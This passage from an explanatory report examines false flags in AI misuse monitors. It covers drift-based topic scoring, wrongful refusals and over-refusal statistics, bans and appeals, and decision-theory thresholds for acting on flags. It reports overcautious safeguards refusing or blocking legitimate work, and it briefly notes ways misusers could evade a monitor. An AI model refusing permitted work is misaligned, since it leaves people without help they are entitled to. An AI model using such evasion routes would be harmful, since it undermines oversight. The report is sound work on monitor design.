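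Some users can still have a much higher false positive rate than the average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% on the much harder chemistry questions from GPQA. A research chemist could therefore be refused regularly even if almost nobody else was. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so the high rate seems to be partly due to the classifiers' limited capability.

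Broader safeguards trigger much more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they detected a request in one of these areas, an older model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure includes real misuse and many requests that the company had chosen to redirect, such as most requests about biology and chemistry, so it isn't a false positive rate. But if the rate were 5% and only one session in a thousand were misuse, at least 98% of the affected sessions would be innocent.

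Many of these interventions result from Anthropic's choice to block some harmless or low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin", in order to be more certain of stopping dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In August, the company changed the biology classifiers, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the older model for biology questions in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without the starting rate for each subject, these reductions don't show how many innocent sessions the classifiers still interrupt.

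## What does a false flag cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

The harm from a false flag depends mostly on what the flag triggers. If a monitor wrongly flags the Sunday baker for asking about a cover letter, the result could be an unread log entry or a closed account. There are published figures on refusals and suspensions, but few on milder responses, and none are specific to topic changes.

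### Log entries and warnings

A log entry does the user almost no harm as long as nobody looks at it. But the company holds a record that links an innocent person to suspected misuse, and outsiders can ask for stored data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. That is very few compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT, and there is no sign that flags led to any of the requests.

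A warning interrupts the user and may make an innocent person wary of asking legitimate questions. It is hard to find out how often this happens. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service in its EU figures, so those totals combine one of the mildest responses with one of the harshest.

### Refusals

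A refusal leaves the user without an answer, at least for a while. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people in the United States a reason for asking something, then had them rate a chatbot's reply. Flat refusals such as "I can't answer that" reduced people's satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again the most. Replies with general information but no usable details reduced them less than half as much. Each participant saw single, pre-written replies, so the study doesn't show what people do after a refusal.

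*Useless but Safe?* studies that next step with simulated users. It starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram for a marketing course. A language model then followed a script to write the user's follow-ups. The researchers measured how much harmless, relevant information each of 14 models supplied, using a checklist of about 18 items per request.

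| What the model was answering | Share of the checklist supplied (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 11–38% |
| The request with its purpose stated | 25–72% |
| A whole conversation in which the user never explains | 15–50% |
| A whole conversation in which the user explains | 37–75% |

Users can recover a lot of help after a wrong refusal, but mainly by explaining themselves. Thirteen of the 14 models gave more information over a conversation in which the user explained the request than in a single reply to a request that stated its purpose. This comparison favors conversations, since several replies can hold more information than one.

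Stating an innocent reason raised the share supplied in the next reply by about 16 points over the model's average, while arguing with the refusal lowered it by 7. Moving to a related subtopic raised it by almost 9. Gradually changing the topic is therefore one way an innocent user gets around a mistaken refusal, and a monitor that scores drift could count it against them.

Explanations also reduced safety. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first reply to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of the increase must come from longer conversations having more replies that could be harmful.

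Real users don't always try again. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and found that something got in the way of the user's goal in 49.7% of them. The obstacles were mostly vague requests, misunderstandings and the model's limitations, not refusals. In 78.7% of the affected conversations, the user tried to fix the problem. In the rest, some users left the repair to the assistant, and others dropped the topic and asked about something unrelated. The analysis doesn't capture people who left the chat, so it can't show how many gave up.

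A wrong refusal can therefore cause an abrupt topic change. In the framework that Mishra and colleagues tested, a user who gives up and asks about something else could raise two signals at once. Drift goes up because the subject has changed, and the refusal signal may go up because the assistant has stopped refusing.

Repeated refusals are worse than single ones. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines emotionally and ethically sensitive chats, found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the conversation reaches an "interactional dead end" and users then escalate or stop. A monitor that measures drift from the opening could easily cause such repetition, because the score stays high as long as the user stays on the new topic. In *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, yurukusa (2026) describes a similar problem with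 a different kind of safeguard, which blocked every later message in the session after one wrongful block. That source is a user's compilation of complaints, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Staff reading a private chat

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) explains that staff may review flagged content before deciding what to do. This protects innocent users from automated penalties, but it means a stranger reads their conversation. The document doesn't state how many chats staff read or how many of those turn out to be innocent.

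In the earlier example of a million conversations, the detector produced 900 correct flags and 115,884 false ones. If staff read every flagged chat, they would read about 129 innocent ones for each case of misuse. At two minutes each, the innocent chats alone would take more than 3,800 hours to read. Most of those users would never know that staff had read their chats, so they couldn't complain.

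### Suspended accounts

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
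| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

None of these percentages is a false positive rate. The 0.37% leaves out wrongly banned people who didn't appeal, or who appealed and lost. Applying the success rate of appeals to everyone who didn't appeal would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, which is almost certainly far too high because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The bans also cover much more than misuse in chats. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons.

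The success rate of appeals tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become better at correcting mistakes. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

In October 2026, OpenAI wrongly closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse", two days after he described analysing the software on his own Samsung television. He stood to lose about $500 of credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. Support staff confirmed that the bug had closed some accounts by mistake.

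A ban does more harm when the account covers more than the assistant. In November 2026, Google mistakenly suspended a developer's whole account, which can mean losing email, photos and files. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed its protection against hijacked accounts. It also reports that Google told users that misusing Gemini, its assistant, disables only that service, and only after a warning. Anthropic lets people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data, which prevents one of the worst losses.

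False positive rates are usually measured per conversation, but bans apply to people. Suppose a monitor flags 1.2% of innocent conversations, independently of each other. Someone who has 100 conversations a month then has a 70% chance of at least one false flag each month. A rule that suspended people after a single flag would soon suspend most of a service's most active users.

### Who bears the cost

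Most documented complaints come from people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some describe refusals of cybersecurity teaching material and of prompts in Russian. These reports can't show how often false flags occur, and people who file reports on a site for programmers aren't typical users.

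Verified access helps some of these people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that the company's monitors may affect legitimate security work and offers approved researchers more permissive models. Anthropic has a similar scheme, but its *Real-time cyber safeguards* warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked. Neither scheme would help someone whose only unusual behavior is changing the subject.

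With a similarity heuristic, false flags would probably affect different people, namely those who keep one long chat for everything and those who switch languages. This is an inference from how drift scores work, since nobody has measured false flags for either group. People who write in a second language may also lose more from each mistake if they find it harder to explain what they meant. That is also a guess, though explaining recovered the most help in the simulations.

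### When is acting worth it?

Misuse that a monitor misses can do far more harm than a false flag. In 2026, Anthropic blocked several researchers whose use of Claude looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen, and it blocked them because of the concealment, not because they changed the subject.

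A standard rule from decision theory shows when acting on such uncertain evidence makes sense. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged conversation is misuse, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting against an innocent user, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving real misuse alone. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when

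$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the monitor should act only when misuse is more likely than not. With 900 correct flags and 115,884 false ones, the probability $p$ that a flag is correct is only 0.77%, so acting is justified only if a miss is more than about 129 times as bad as a false flag (115,884 / 900).

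Whether it does depends on the response. The costs in this table are invented. The last two columns show how likely misuse must be for each response to be worth it.

| Response | Cost of a false flag | If a miss costs $1,000 | If a miss costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | $0.01 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Warning | $1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Refusal | $5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Staff read the chat | $20 | 2% | 0.002% |
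| Suspended account | $500 | 33% | 0.05% |

If a miss costs $1,000, a flag that is right 0.77% of the time justifies a refusal but not a suspension. Suspending everyone the detector flagged would cost innocent users about $58 million to prevent $900,000 of harm. If a miss costs $1 million, suspension is justified too. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned accounts for romance scams, which are presumably much closer to the $1,000 case than a biological weapon would be.

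The rule holds only if the response stops the misuse, and a log entry doesn't do that unless somebody acts on it. If a warning deters only one misuser in ten, it prevents $100 of harm on average instead of $1,000, so the required probability rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The flag in this example doesn't reach that level. Passing the test also shows only that a response is better than doing nothing, and another response may be better still. For example, a refusal may prevent as much harm as a suspension at a hundredth of the cost.

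The hardest part is quantifying the harm. A false flag harms the innocent user and a miss usually harms the public, while the company that sets the threshold may be little affected by either. There is also no obvious way to measure the harm of having a stranger read a conversation about a divorce.

Anthropic's treatment of biology questions fits the rule fairly well. The company knowingly accepted many false flags on Claude Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it made each one less disruptive by letting an older model answer. That reasoning depends on how dangerous the subject is. The same caution would be much harder to justify towards anyone who changes the subject, because the new subject is usually something harmless, like a cover letter.

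### Judging the request

A monitor that judges what the user is asking for should not flag a request for a cover letter just because it follows a discussion of banana bread. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers of this kind, each of which looks for specific types of policy violation. They still make mistakes, but mostly on requests that resemble harmful ones.

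A model can judge the request while still considering the rest of the conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation before each reply. The training data included 600 conversations that move towards a sensitive but innocent request, to teach the model to answer such requests. They then measured how many harmless prompts on sensitive subjects each system answered in full.

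| System | PHTest (2,077 prompts) | XSTest (250 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with no added defence | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| *TRACE* | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| NBF, a filter that uses embeddings of the conversation | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| STAIR, another method that reasons before replying | 44.1% | 62.0% |

*TRACE* answered about as many harmless prompts as the model with no added defence. The embedding filter lost almost 11 points on PHTest but almost nothing on XSTest, so how often it causes wrong refusals depends a lot on which harmless prompts people send. STAIR reasons about requests and still scored low, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent wrong refusals.

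The sensitive but innocent conversations may explain part of the result. After a first stage of training, which apparently left these conversations out, the model answered 85.8% of the PHTest prompts. A second stage included them and raised this to 93.0%, but it also used a different training method. All the test prompts are single messages, so the scores don't measure how the model handles a long chat or a change of subject.

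This approach also conflicts somewhat with letting users explain themselves. Miah and colleagues list a claimed academic purpose among the possible signs of manipulation, but in *Useless but Safe?*, explanations like "I'm researching this for a class" recovered the most help. Malicious users can give the same explanation, and a simulation in which every user is innocent can't show how often they would succeed.

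### Dividing the chat at topic changes

A monitor could use a topic change to divide the chat into parts and score each part separately, instead of treating the change as suspicious. In the longer baking chat, where the user moved from a recipe to a cover letter and then four revisions, drift from the opening stayed at 1 for the last five messages. If the monitor started a new part at the cover letter, it would compare the revisions with the letter, and their drift would be 0 in that simplified example.

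Nobody appears to have tested whether dividing a chat by topic and scoring each part separately reduces false flags in real chats. Sheta and colleagues found that one detector worked better on one model when it scored single messages instead of whole conversations. This suggests that scoring smaller pieces can help, but they didn't divide the chats by topic. More parts also mean more chances of a false flag. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, a chat with five parts has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag.

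The software would sometimes put the boundaries in the wrong places, and someone misusing the AI could reset the score by asking about something unrelated, such as bread. The monitor would also have to carry serious concerns over from one part to the next, or it would lose them when the subject changed. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined conversations in which users mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help and then changed the subject. Chatbots suggested help again in 53.6% of 2,550 conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 99.3% of its conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%.

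### Setting thresholds on the right chats

A designer can also set the threshold using real innocent chats that match the service's own in length, language and task. False flags jumped when Sheta and colleagues moved from synthetic chats to WildChat, which is good evidence that unrealistic examples can lead to more false flags. There is less evidence on how closely the chats have to match.

Matching takes a lot of data. Five languages, four kinds of task and three ranges of length make 60 groups. If the monitor flags none of the conversations sampled from a group, the designer needs a sample of about 300 to be 95% confident that the group's false positive rate is below 1%, or about 18,000 conversations for all 60 groups. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the total to about 180,000. Public collections have plenty of English conversations but may not have enough in many other languages.

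### Milder responses and second checks

Under the decision rule, weak signals call for mild responses, and the mildest useful response is probably another automated check. Suppose the 116,784 flagged conversations go to a slower classifier that correctly flags 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent conversations. It would flag 855 cases of misuse and about 1,159 innocent conversations. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.8% to 42%, and acting on a flag would be justified even if a miss is only about 1.4 times as harmful as a false flag. The second check would miss 45 cases of misuse, in addition to the 100 that the first detector missed.

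This calculation assumes that innocent chats with high drift are no harder for the second classifier to classify correctly than other innocent chats. That is plausible if the classifier judges the request, but much less so if it also relies on embeddings. The calculation also doesn't show that drift is a good first check. Checking the same number of randomly chosen chats would take just as much work, so a designer would have to show that drift finds considerably more misuse than random selection does.

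When a monitor acts, telling the user makes any mistake easier to correct. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and made the switch to another model visible to users. However, visible safeguards are easier for attackers to probe.

The vague replies that people preferred in the study by Zheng and colleagues have the same problem. They gave general information without saying that the chatbot was holding anything back. Users may find this less annoying than a refusal, but someone who doesn't realise that the assistant has misjudged them has no reason to explain.
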